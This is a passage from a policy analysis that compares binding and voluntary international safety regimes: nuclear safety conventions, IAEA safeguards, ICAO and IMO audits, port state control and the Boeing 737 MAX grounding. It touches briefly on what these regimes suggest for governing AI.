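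The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety met on 9 February 2015 and dropped the proposed amendment the same day. Instead, they unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, a non-binding text that Grossi had offered as a compromise.

American officials and industry feared that the amendment would force old reactors to add the features of the newest designs, at a cost that would close many of them. They also disputed that this was the best way to reduce risk. According to Hibbs, European regulators had for years made owners keep upgrading their plants, which the owners could afford as monopolies in regulated electricity markets. In his account, American regulators had relied on cheaper, less intrusive measures that they considered effective. Russia also opposed the amendment, although it had earlier wanted compulsory standards. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety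 Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* reports that officials from both countries thought it would be divisive to impose the EU's rules everywhere. The EU had issued its own binding directive on upgrading old reactors the previous July.

Manufacturers also had a stake, because some reactors are designed to hold a molten core inside the reactor vessel and others to catch it outside. The parties would still have had to decide exactly what the amendment required, and each manufacturer wanted its government to make sure the answer did not favour a competitor.

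Supporters replied that a convention without benchmarks was too soft to make plants safer. France's regulator, quoted by Hibbs, regretted that the declaration did not strengthen anyone's legal obligations. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, wrote online that the resistance was "mainly politically motivated", though Bloomberg quotes him as accepting that many countries feared the cost of upgrades. He also acknowledged, in World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*, that domestic reasons would have kept too many countries from ratifying the amendment.

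Ratification was a serious obstacle. An amendment takes effect only after three quarters of the parties have ratified it, which at the time meant 58 of 77. In 2005, governments had amended the convention on protecting nuclear material from theft, and that amendment was still not in force ten years later.

Opponents also argued that some countries with nuclear power would not take part in a convention with compulsory technical rules. This is the weaker of their arguments, because an amendment binds only the parties that ratify it. The United States could have stayed in the convention and declined the new duty. Grossi had a different worry, telling the conference that a "two tiered, two speed" system would be a clear loss. Such a system would have had a real drawback, since peer review works best when everyone is reviewed against the same duties, but it would also have let the willing majority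 bind themselves.

Although the declaration is not binding, it kept much of the Swiss proposal. For new plants it is more specific than the amendment, adding the aim of avoiding early releases and releases large enough to require long-term protective measures. For existing plants it asks for regular safety assessments and for improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable", which adds little because the convention already required reasonably practicable improvements. National rules are to take the IAEA's standards into account, and the parties promised to report on the declaration's principles at future review meetings. As Abbott and Snidal's theory of soft law would predict, the parties accepted more detail once it no longer bound them, but the text on existing plants did not become more demanding.

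### The April 2026 review

According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026) on the latest review meeting, the convention that forms the binding part of this system had 98 parties, made up of 97 states and Euratom, the European atomic energy community. It had 77 parties in 2015. Iran, which runs a power reactor at Bushehr, was not a party.

| April 2026 review | Parties |
|---|---|
| Parties to the convention | 98 |
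| Attended | 87 |
| Attended but gave no presentation | 8 |
| Filed no national report | 13 |
| Filed the report late | 11 |
| Asked no written questions | 33 |

Almost a quarter of the parties therefore missed the deadline or never reported, though reporting is a legal duty and the easiest one in the treaty to check. None of the 13 that filed nothing has a nuclear power plant, and China was the only late filer with plants in operation, so the record is less alarming than it looks. Liberia, which would have to approve any nuclear-powered merchant ship under its flag, had joined since the previous meeting but filed no report and did not attend. Its absence does not affect the safety of any existing power plant, but it raises doubts about Liberia's readiness to judge a reactor.

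Participation was strong among the other parties. Governments submitted 5,481 written questions and received answers to all but 79. Bangladesh, which is building its first plant, was one of three parties that answered none. The groups identified 164 challenges for countries to address and made 57 suggestions, but the parties noticed that different groups had judged reports differently despite a checklist meant to ensure consistency. Only 12 parties had put their reports on the IAEA's website by the time of the meeting. The remaining reports were due to appear there 90 days after the meeting unless the governments that wrote them objected.

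The summary report records that the parties recalled their commitment to the Vienna Declaration's principles and that national reports "confirmed continued alignment" with them. It does not count the plants that governments had upgraded or name any country that had fallen behind. The parties negotiate this text by consensus, so any criticism of a party would have needed that party's agreement. The record shows that the declaration is still on the agenda after eleven years, but not whether it made reactors safer.

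The war in Ukraine exposed another limit. Russia has occupied the Zaporizhzhia plant since 2022 and tried to report on it as its own. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) argued that only Ukraine may report on the plant. But Ukraine cannot regulate a plant it does not control. The meeting's summary records that one unnamed party could only partly fulfil its duties for this reason, and a footnote refers readers to the disagreeing statements.

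### Why safeguards are binding

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, allows only five states to have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other parties promise not to acquire them but keep the right to use nuclear energy peacefully. An enrichment plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for a bomb, so a government could use a civil programme to hide its preparation of a weapon.

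A country that kept its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons would be in danger if a rival secretly broke the same promise. Each government therefore needs evidence that the others are keeping it. Voluntary inspections would not provide that evidence, because a government with something to hide would decline them, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material.

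The IAEA cannot inspect a state under that article alone. The state must first conclude its own agreement with the agency. The agency's older safeguards rules from 1965, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), also bind only through an agreement in force. This resembles the IMO's method of giving an advisory code legal force through a treaty clause, except that the IAEA needs a separate agreement with each state.

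### What inspectors can do

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the state must declare all its nuclear material and keep accounts of it. At a fuel factory, for example, the operator records how much uranium arrives, leaves and remains. The state sends these figures and the design of the factory to the IAEA. Inspectors visit to check the records against the material. They count and weigh items, take samples, and leave cameras and seals so that they can tell on their next visit whether anyone has moved anything. The aim is to detect the loss of enough material for a bomb early enough for other states to respond. For highly enriched uranium, the agency uses 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope uranium-235 as the threshold.

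Routine inspections cover agreed points in declared facilities. The Additional Protocol, a separate agreement, gives inspectors more information and wider access. A state has to report on its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can go to any place on a nuclear site, sometimes at two hours' notice, and to other locations usually at 24 hours' notice. They can wipe surfaces to collect microscopic traces that reveal past enrichment. The state may restrict what they see to protect commercial secrets, but it still has to find a way to answer the agency's question.

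States can choose whether to conclude an Additional Protocol, but the protocol binds any state that brings it into force. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counted 188 states without nuclear weapons at the end of 2024. Of these, 137 had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol in force, 47 had only the agreement, and four had neither. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that Saint Vincent and the Grenadines has since added a protocol, and that Guinea and Somalia have brought both instruments into force. If nothing else has changed, 140 states now have both, 46 have only the agreement, and Equatorial Guinea and South Sudan have neither.

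The five recognized nuclear powers also have safeguards agreements, but these are voluntary, and the countries choose which facilities to offer for inspection, according to Nuclear Engineering International. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and their agreements cover only specific facilities or material.

With only a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA can conclude that the material a state declared has stayed in peaceful use. If the state also has a protocol, the IAEA can start the evaluation needed to reach the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, meaning that it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) counts 74 states with the broader conclusion for 2022. The EU's statement counts 75 for 2025, with another 63 still being evaluated.

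States with very little nuclear material can have a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the inspection rules in their safeguards agreements. The IAEA decided in 2005 that the original version was a weakness in the system and revised it. Fifteen states still had the old version at the end of 2024, and the agency no longer draws any conclusion about them.

The IAEA's safeguards work is substantial. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras.

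### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force from 1972. Inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Meanwhile, scientists were working on enriching uranium for a bomb in other buildings at the centre and at undeclared sites. After invading Kuwait in 1990, the government also started a crash programme to extract weapon-grade uranium from the fuel that inspectors had been checking, but the Gulf War interrupted it. Inspectors found the hidden enrichment work in 1991, after the Security Council gave them far wider powers as part of the ceasefire.

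Iraq had broken its binding agreement. Inspectors missed this because they were checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct, not whether it was complete. The agency could in principle request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used this right to search for an undeclared site and had little information about where one might be.

The IAEA's Board then confirmed the right to special inspections and asked states to submit the designs of new facilities as soon as they decided to build them. Inspectors began to take environmental samples and to use information from other governments. Some changes needed new legal authority, so in 1997 the Board approved the model for the Additional Protocol. A tutorial from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, attributes the reform to the case of Iraq, North Korea's refusal to cooperate, and South Africa's disclosure that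 it had secretly built and dismantled nuclear weapons.

Because the Additional Protocol is voluntary, a government can still refuse inspectors the access that would have exposed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Iran signed an additional protocol in 2003 but has never brought it into force. According to the IAEA (2025), Iran applied it voluntarily until 2006 and provisionally from 2016, and stopped in February 2021.

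Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement remains binding, but inspectors have seen little beyond the Bushehr power station since June 2025, when the Board found Iran in breach of the agreement and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs by the agency's measure if Iran enriched it further. The agency no longer knows where this uranium is. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, the first such referral in 20 years. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that four Western governments accused Tehran of "stonewalling" in November.

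Iran denies seeking a bomb, and the IAEA accepts that attacks on inspected sites created an unprecedented situation. The case is therefore a poor test of what binding inspections achieve in peacetime, but it shows that the IAEA cannot force a country to admit inspectors. Its power is to declare publicly that it can no longer vouch for a country. A government would find it much harder to make a similar declaration about another country's reactor safety.

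### Whether the contrast makes sense

The safety and safeguards systems may differ because of who bears the risk. A state that runs a reactor carelessly mainly endangers itself and its neighbours, so it already has reason to improve and needs advice more than policing. A state that secretly diverts uranium gains a weapon while other states bear the danger, so those states need to verify its conduct.

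The accidents partly support this. According to Bloomberg, Fukushima drove 160,000 people from their homes, all of them in Japan, and Japan had at least as much to lose from a badly sited plant as any foreign government. The 1986 notification convention also fits. A government may gain from hiding an accident, at least for a few days, while its neighbours need the information, and the treaty imposes a specific duty to notify them.

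But the people in a state who make decisions about nuclear safety are often not the people most at risk. A utility may save money on a sea wall and officials may approve the plant, while the families nearby live with the danger. Japan's national interest in avoiding a meltdown did not lead it to create an independent regulator before the Fukushima accident. Neglecting safety can also be profitable, and the dispute over the Swiss amendment was largely about who would pay. An accident can also harm people in other countries, as Chernobyl did.

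Aviation is harder to explain by self-interest, because ICAO audits governments' safety oversight even though few of them gain a strategic advantage from poor oversight. Poor oversight puts foreign passengers at risk, and other states have to decide whether to recognize the certificates a government issues. Nuclear plants stay where they are, so a government has less immediate need to rely on another regulator's work. This difference may explain the weak checks on reactor safety just as well as self-interest does.

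Nuclear material is also easier to verify than safety. An inspector can weigh uranium and see whether a seal has been broken. Deciding whether a regulator is independent enough, or an upgrade "reasonably practicable", takes judgement, so a compulsory inspection might only add another disputed opinion. This difficulty is limited, though, because the IAEA's expert teams already make such judgements when governments invite them.

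Power also helps explain why safeguards are more binding than safety standards. The United States wanted binding inspections for countries without nuclear weapons but rejected binding upgrades for its own reactors. The nuclear powers accept safeguards at home only on terms they choose. One can defend this because diversion in a country that already has an arsenal changes little, but it also means that the most intrusive rules fall mainly on states with less influence over them. In return, those states got access to nuclear technology and trade. Countries get no similar reward for accepting compulsory reactor standards.

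As a rule of thumb, governments have accepted intrusive verification where secret cheating would hurt those who comply, and where inspectors also had something to measure and compliance earned a worthwhile benefit. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" are usually modelled on the agency's safeguards work. They need to specify what inspectors would measure instead of uranium and what states would gain by complying.

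## How compliance is checked and how uniform it is

ICAO adopted rules on fatigue among air traffic controllers in 2016, and they have applied to every member state since 2020. ICAO reports that by the end of 2024 only 52 per cent of states had set national limits on controllers' hours, and 30 per cent had shown that they monitored how the limits worked.

International rules can differ between countries at three levels: the text that states adopt, the national law that implements it, and the practice of officials, surveyors and companies. Each kind of evidence covers only some of these levels.

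| Evidence | What it measures | Level of uniformity |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification counts | How many states have joined a treaty | Text |
| Notices of difference in aviation | Where states report departing from a Standard | Mostly national law |
| ICAO and IMO audits | Governments' laws, staff, inspections and penalties | National law and official practice |
| Port inspections | The condition of ships and their crews | Practice |
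| Bans and ratings by other states | One government's confidence in a foreign regulator or airline | Practice, as that government judges it |

### ICAO's audits of governments

ICAO started its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme in 1999, after a rise in air accidents. Its auditors check a country's aviation authorities for eight "critical elements", which ICAO considers necessary for effective safety oversight. The table gives the average score for each element among the 159 states with results from the current version of the programme.

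| Critical element | What a state needs | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aviation legislation | A law that lets officials regulate and inspect | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| 2. Operating regulations | Detailed rules that match ICAO's annexes | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| 3. State system | Authorities with clear duties, staff and money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Qualified staff | Inspectors with the right training | 48.5 | 63.2 |
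| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, procedures and equipment for inspectors | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| 6. Licensing and certification | Checks before a person or company may operate | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspections after approval | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Action to make operators fix problems, including penalties | 55.1 | 57.1 |

Auditors work through a list of protocol questions, of which there were 790 in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024. Each question belongs to one critical element and one of eight subject areas, such as airworthiness, pilot licensing or accident investigation. If the state cannot provide enough evidence on a question, ICAO issues a finding and marks the question "not satisfactory". Some questions do not apply to every state. A country that builds no aircraft, for example, does not have to answer questions about aircraft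 design. The resulting score is called effective implementation (EI):

EI (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

If 70 of the 790 questions do not apply to a country and 495 of its answers to the other 720 are satisfactory, its score is 495 ÷ 720 = 68.75 per cent, almost exactly the world average. If it then resolves 36 of its 225 findings, its score rises by five percentage points.

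The formula gives every question the same weight, so a country can gain as much by writing a missing manual as by starting to suspend airlines that ignore its orders. ICAO therefore also calculates one score for elements 6 to 8, which concern implementation, and another for the questions that matter most for operational safety.

### Results from 2022 to 2024

The average score was 68.67 per cent at the end of 2024, up from 62.47 per cent ten years earlier. Airworthiness had the highest average of the eight subject areas, at 82.5 per cent, and accident investigation the lowest, at 56.05 per cent. Only 44 per cent of states had an independent authority to investigate accidents, and fewer than a quarter had a proper training programme for investigators.

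Among the critical elements, the resolution of safety issues scored lowest, at 57.14 per cent, followed by surveillance at 63.07 per cent. Governments are better at writing aviation rules than at making airlines and airports follow them, and the gap has grown. The average for elements 1 to 5, which cover laws, organization and staff, was less than two points above the average for elements 6 to 8 in 2014 and more than seven points above it in 2024.

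About 45 per cent of states had not finished setting up a programme to inspect airlines after certifying them. About 40 per cent had no working procedure for escalating penalties, from fines to suspension, when airlines did not correct faults in time. Staffing is a large part of the problem. ICAO found that 45 per cent of states did not ensure that their authorities could recruit and keep enough qualified technical staff, partly because the industry pays more.

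ICAO's regional averages differ much more for official practice than for aviation law.

| Region | Aviation legislation (%) | Surveillance (%) | Resolution of safety issues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 84.5 | 76.8 | 70.5 |
| Middle East | 83.7 | 68.0 | 60.9 |
| South America | 78.3 | 62.1 | 63.9 |
| North America, Central America and Caribbean | 74.5 | 58.1 | 56.6 |
| Asia and Pacific | 69.0 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
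| Western and Central Africa | 82.6 | 48.5 | 35.7 |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 73.5 | 46.4 | 37.6 |

The states of western and central Africa score almost as high as those of Europe on legislation but about half as high on resolving safety issues. Comparing only the statutes would therefore make the two regions' safety regimes look nearly the same.

Regional averages for surveillance are nevertheless converging. Between 2014 and 2024 the two African averages rose by about 13 and 14 points, while the average for North America, Central America and the Caribbean fell by almost one. That region's average for resolving safety issues fell by more than seven points, so part of the convergence came from decline outside Africa.

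In July 2026 ICAO reported a worldwide average of 69 per cent for 2025 and described this as a continued improvement. The change from 68.67 per cent is too small to show much. ICAO also introduced a new set of questions during 2025, and recalculates scores when the questions change. The main weaknesses were still in resolving safety issues, the supply of qualified staff and surveillance.

### How current the scores are

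The 2024 average leaves out 34 of ICAO's 193 members. ICAO had never audited six of them: Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen. It had last audited the other 28 before the current version of the programme began about ten years earlier.

Results for the remaining 159 states can also be old. ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* records 15 safety audits that year. At that pace, auditors would need almost 13 years to visit every member.

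States can also ask ICAO to postpone an audit. Ten did so from 2022 to 2024, and *Insight* (2026), the audit programme's newsletter, reports seven postponements in 2025. Some states have good reasons, such as a conflict or a change of government. But states that expect a bad result have the strongest reason to delay, so postponements probably inflate the average. In the same newsletter, the official in charge of the programme said they wanted to explore time limits on old results, though ICAO had not decided on any.

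Old scores are unreliable because results can change considerably between audits. ICAO compared the latest and previous results of states it had audited more than once since 2014. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of almost 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. A fall could mean that an authority lost its experienced inspectors, or that different auditors judged the same system more strictly. The comparison does not show which explanation is right, so a difference of a few points between two countries means little.

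### Significant safety concerns

ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" when a finding is too urgent to leave to a slow programme of corrections. This happens when a state lets the holder of a licence or approval keep using it without meeting the minimum requirements, which creates an immediate risk to international aviation. For example, an authority might allow an airline to fly abroad without ever checking that it could maintain its aircraft.

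ICAO's *Discussions on SSC and CAP* says the Council approved the procedure in 2006. Auditors can raise a preliminary concern during a visit, and ICAO can raise one at any other time. ICAO then confirms or dismisses it. If ICAO confirms the concern, it gives the detailed findings to all member states so they can decide how to protect their own passengers, and it publishes the names of the states involved.

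A safety concern means that the government's oversight is too weak to ensure that airlines and airports follow the standards. ICAO cautions that it does not necessarily mean that a particular airline or airport is unsafe. ICAO rarely uses the procedure and identified only one new safety concern in 2025.

ICAO issued a Significant Safety Concern (SSC) against Thailand in 2015. Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand* reports that the country met only 21 of the 100 criteria that auditors inspected that January, with problems in areas such as personnel licensing and training. ICAO could not stop Thai airlines from flying, but other governments could, and their responses varied.

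### IMO's audits

IMO audits how governments carry out their duties as flag, port and coastal states. It audits them against the IMO Instruments Implementation Code, which sets out what a state must do to give the shipping conventions full effect. IMO finished the first round of compulsory audits in 2026 and will begin the second in July 2027. In the second round, it plans to monitor states continuously and use risk to decide which to audit first.

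IMO does not publish a score for each state. IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme* explains that its secretariat combines the results of several audits in anonymous summaries. Anyone can look up a country's aviation scores on ICAO's website and compare them with the world average. A cargo owner can therefore see how well Liberia oversees airlines, but IMO's summaries do not show how well it oversees ships, which is a much larger business there.

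The latest analysis covers 112 audits from 2016 to 2024. The *III 12 Summary Report* (2026) by Bureau Veritas, a French classification society, lists five areas where auditors repeatedly found shortcomings: implementation, enforcement, improvement, strategy and the delegation of authority. The most frequent findings concerned the opening articles of SOLAS and MARPOL, under which parties promise to give the treaties effect, and the duty to send IMO information about seafarers' training. These findings pointed to missing or inadequate national laws in many countries that had joined the conventions.

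Weak enforcement also often had a legal cause. According to Bureau Veritas, 52 per cent of the enforcement shortcomings came from a lack of any enforcement measures, 17.4 per cent from ineffective monitoring, and 14.2 per cent from a lack of qualified or trained staff. These figures only partly support IMO's explanation that poor flag state performance comes from a lack of expertise and resources. A government with no fines for unsafe ships needs legislation before it needs more inspectors, although it may also lack the lawyers to draft that legislation.

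These percentages are shares of findings, not of countries, so a few badly organized administrations could account for many findings. The summaries also do not show how many states have no penalties. The results are therefore hard to compare with ICAO's, where legislation has the highest average of the eight elements.

IMO is also starting to address the vague wording that makes some of its rules hard to audit. InterManager's *IMO Sub-Committee on Implementation of IMO Instruments, 12th Session (III 12)* (2026) reports that in July 2026 delegates set up a group to list every provision that leaves something "to the satisfaction of the Administration" and to write guidance on them. Until governments have that guidance, an auditor can check that a flag state made a decision but has little basis for calling it too lenient.

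### Inspecting foreign ships

Port state control can reveal problems that an audit of a government's offices would miss, because inspectors board the ships. It also extends the reach of the rules, because the 1978 protocol to SOLAS requires parties to apply the convention's requirements as necessary to ensure that ships from non-parties receive "no more favourable treatment". MARPOL has a similar rule.

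Countries that have joined SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, apply its standards to visiting ships even when those ships are registered in countries that have not joined. If Liberia had never joined, a Liberian bulk carrier would still have to satisfy Dutch inspectors in Rotterdam that its lifeboats were safe. The inspectors would have to look more closely because the ship would have no SOLAS certificate. Liberia would have no duty to pass a law or survey its ships, but the ships would have to comply in order to use the port. Without this rule, owners could avoid the convention by registering their ships in a country that had not ratified it.

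Nine regional agreements coordinate ship inspections, and the US Coast Guard runs its own system. The oldest is the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) of 1982, between the maritime authorities of 28 countries, all in Europe except Canada, with Russia suspended since 2022. The memorandum is not a treaty, so governments are using a non-binding arrangement to enforce binding conventions, though EU law obliges member states to carry out the inspections.

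Each ship has a risk profile based on factors such as its age, type, flag, operator and classification society. Inspectors visit high-risk ships about every six months and low-risk ships every two to three years. Inspectors can ban a ship from ports in the region after repeated detentions.

The Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) reports 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found deficiencies in 9,879 (60 per cent) and detained ships in 688 (4.18 per cent). They also banned 19 ships. Fire safety accounted for the most deficiencies, about 17 per cent. The detention rate was 2.99 per cent in 2019 and has stayed above 3.8 per cent since 2022. The Paris MoU found no particular kind of deficiency that explained the increase.

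### White, grey and black lists

The Paris MoU ranks flags by their detentions over three years. A flag needs at least 30 inspections in that time to be ranked (Paris MoU, *White, Grey and Black List*). The current lists, which apply until July 2027, have 40 white flags, 19 grey and 10 black (Paris MoU, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026).

| Flag | List | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate |
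|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | White | 299 | 0 | 0% |
| Sweden | White | 312 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Norway | White | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% |
| Marshall Islands | White | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% |
| Liberia | White | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
| Panama | White | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
| Comoros | Black | 254 | 59 | 23.2% |
| Tanzania | Black | 205 | 59 | 28.8% |
| Cameroon | Black | 138 | 44 | 31.9% |

The lists use a benchmark detention rate of 7 per cent, with a margin on either side that is wider for flags with few inspections. With 5,731 inspections, Panama could have had up to 369 detentions and stayed on the white list, while more than 433 would have put it on the black list. India had one detention in 45 inspections, a rate of 2.2 per cent, but it is on the grey list because so few inspections do not rule out a much worse record.

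The benchmark is 7 per cent and the average detention rate over the three years was about 4 per cent, so a flag can be worse than average and still be on the white list, as Panama and Liberia are. Being on the white list therefore means only that a flag is clearly better than a fairly lenient benchmark.

### Open registries

An open registry accepts ships whose owners have no real connection with the registry's country. Critics call such registries flags of convenience and argue that owners use them to escape strict rules and high costs. A registry that earns fees from each ship has a reason to overlook defects, since it can lose ships to a competitor if it is strict.

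The Paris figures support this criticism for some open registries and not for others. The Cayman Islands, which also registers foreign owners' ships, had no detentions. The Marshall Islands' detention rate was below the average for all flags, and Liberia's was only slightly above it. Cameroon, Comoros and Tanzania also accept foreign-owned ships, and between a quarter and a third of inspections of their ships ended in detention.

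The ten black-listed flags accounted for about 5 per cent of inspections and about a fifth of detentions. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands accounted for about 35 per cent of inspections and 39 per cent of detentions. Measures against the black-listed flags would therefore not affect most detained ships, although a ship flying one of those flags is far more likely to be in poor condition.

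Port state control gives the large registers a commercial reason to maintain standards. A ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag is on the white list and has shown that IMO has audited it. Low-risk ships face fewer inspections and delays, which makes a register with a good record more attractive to shipowners. A small register that attracts old ships with low fees has less to gain, because many of those ships would not qualify anyway.

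The lists do not adjust for the age or type of ships, so a register with many old cargo ships will tend to look worse than one with new tankers, even if its surveyors are equally careful. This only partly excuses a poor record, since a register can refuse ships it cannot supervise.

### What port inspections miss

Inspectors choose riskier ships more often, which is a sensible use of their time. The 4.18 per cent detention rate is therefore probably higher than the rate for a random sample of the world fleet would be.

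Some of the worst ships may escape port inspections. The Paris MoU warns of ships that pass through its members' coastal waters without entering port. It also reports a rise in "false flags" and fraudulent certificates. Port state control depends on ships needing to trade with countries that inspect them, and a ship carrying sanctioned oil may not need to.

Inspectors' own practice also varies. According to *Record number of inspections carried out by Tokyo MOU in 2025*, members of the equivalent agreement for Asia and the Pacific carried out a record 35,546 inspections in 2025, and their detention rate fell while the Paris rate rose. This may be because the two regions receive different ships, but inspectors may also disagree about which defects justify a detention. The totals are not enough to tell how much each factor matters.

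InterManager reports that delegates at an IMO meeting in July 2026 agreed on a framework for a training manual for new port inspectors and continued to discuss what qualifications inspectors need. Marine insurers and others had asked whether IMO's audits of states could check these qualifications more consistently. The delegates decided not to change the audits for now and recommended more training and support instead.

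### Refusing to accept foreign certificates

Aviation depends more on mutual recognition than on inspections at the destination. Article 33 of the Chicago Convention requires states to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences, but only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. A government that doubts whether a foreign regulator applies those standards can argue that this condition is not met and restrict airlines from that regulator's country.

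Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated the aviation regulators of countries whose airlines fly to the United States or sell seats on American carriers' flights under their own codes. Category 1 means that the regulator meets ICAO's standards, and Category 2 means that it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing US services under closer supervision but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot put their codes on those airlines' flights. Because the rating applies to the regulator, these restrictions also affect well-run airlines from that country.

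Since 2006 the EU has published a list of airlines that it bans or restricts. It can list a single airline or every airline that a country certifies. In June 2025 it banned all airlines from Tanzania and Suriname because of weak oversight. In April 2022 it banned 21 Russian airlines because Russia had let them fly foreign-owned aircraft without valid certificates of airworthiness.

The US and the EU drew different conclusions from much the same evidence about Thailand. In December 2015, after ICAO had declared a safety concern, the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2, while the EU decided not to ban any Thai airline. ICAO withdrew its concern in 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand to Category 1 until 2025.

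These measures put pressure on governments that an audit alone cannot, because airlines that lose business ask their governments to fix the problem. But only governments with large markets have this power. If Tuvalu refused to recognize a foreign regulator, it would affect very few airlines. Countries that face a ban can also complain that a rival is judging them instead of an international body. The US and EU decisions have some legitimacy because they rely on ICAO's standards, though each interprets those standards for itself. Governments could use access to their markets in the same way to enforce safety rules for AI.

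### The Boeing 737 MAX

The ratings are based on the assumption that the main danger comes from countries with weak regulators. But in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, other states lost confidence in a leading state's regulator.

The country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft certifies the design, and other authorities rely heavily on that work when they approve the aircraft themselves. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017. The aircraft's new MCAS software could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Faulty sensor readings had triggered the software on both flights.

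China grounded its airlines' 737 MAX fleet the day after the second crash. Over the next two days Singapore, Australia, Britain, the EU, India and Canada, among others, grounded the aircraft or closed their airspace to it. The FAA defended the aircraft's airworthiness until 13 March, when it also grounded the model, citing new evidence from the crash site and satellite data. For three days many governments had treated an American certificate as insufficient, although they had not completed investigations of their own.

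Article 33 of the Chicago Convention did not stop governments from closing their airspace to the 737 MAX, because the convention also lets a state temporarily restrict flights over its territory for public safety, provided that it treats aircraft of all other nationalities alike. Governments that banned every 737 MAX, whatever its registration, could rely on that power without accusing the United States of falling below ICAO's standards.

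The FAA then invited experts from nine foreign authorities to join American officials in reviewing the certification. Their report, published in October 2019, found that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees, as US law allowed. The United States had adopted the international standards and written them into detailed national law, but the FAA's supervision of Boeing had failed.

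Regulators also returned the aircraft to service at different times and under different conditions. The FAA cleared the modified aircraft to fly in November 2020. Canada and the EU followed in January 2021 after their own reviews, and both allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning by disconnecting it, a step the FAA had not included. China approved the modifications in December 2021, and its airlines resumed passenger flights with the aircraft in January 2023. For a time, the aircraft could fly in some countries but not in others, which mutual recognition normally prevents.

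An ICAO audit would probably not have caught the problem, because auditors check whether a regulator has the laws, staff and procedures to certify aircraft, and do not redo the analysis of each control system. The Air Current reports that a later ICAO audit of the FAA found no significant safety concerns, although politicians and safety experts were again criticizing the FAA's oversight of Boeing. Both judgements can be right, because a regulator can have a sound system and still make a fatal mistake. After the crashes, the EU's aviation safety agency began to examine more of the safety-critical features of new American designs itself.

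## Whether binding rules change conduct more than voluntary ones

Nobody can observe how the same states would have behaved if SOLAS or the aviation Standards had been voluntary codes with identical content. So researchers study the question indirectly, through theory, statistical comparisons of treaties, and AI companies' record of keeping non-binding promises.

### The argument for binding form

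The usual argument for binding rules starts from the claim that ratifying a treaty signals commitment. A government normally has to win approval at home and change its laws to ratify one, and it would have little reason to do so if it did not mean to comply. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, regard the care that states take over treaties as the strongest circumstantial evidence that they feel obliged to keep them. Foreign ministries would be unlikely to spend years negotiating duties they expected to ignore. The signal is weaker when a treaty demands little, because an insincere government can then ratify it with little trouble.

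Making a rule binding is also supposed to make the consequences of breaking it worse. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the US-Soviet treaty restricting defences against ballistic missiles. Without the treaty, a Soviet defence system would have been lawful, and the United States would have responded with its own system or another suitable move. Building the same system in breach of the treaty would have provoked a hostile reaction "across the board" and damaged cooperation for a long time.

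A government that wants to break a treaty also faces resistance from its own officials. They cannot weigh the pros and cons of every rule again each time it applies, so they normally follow it, and a colleague who proposes a breach has to persuade them. Other governments, however, can react only to breaches they notice. Each superpower watched the other's missile programme closely, but few governments would notice that a distant country had stopped checking the lifeboats on ships registered there.

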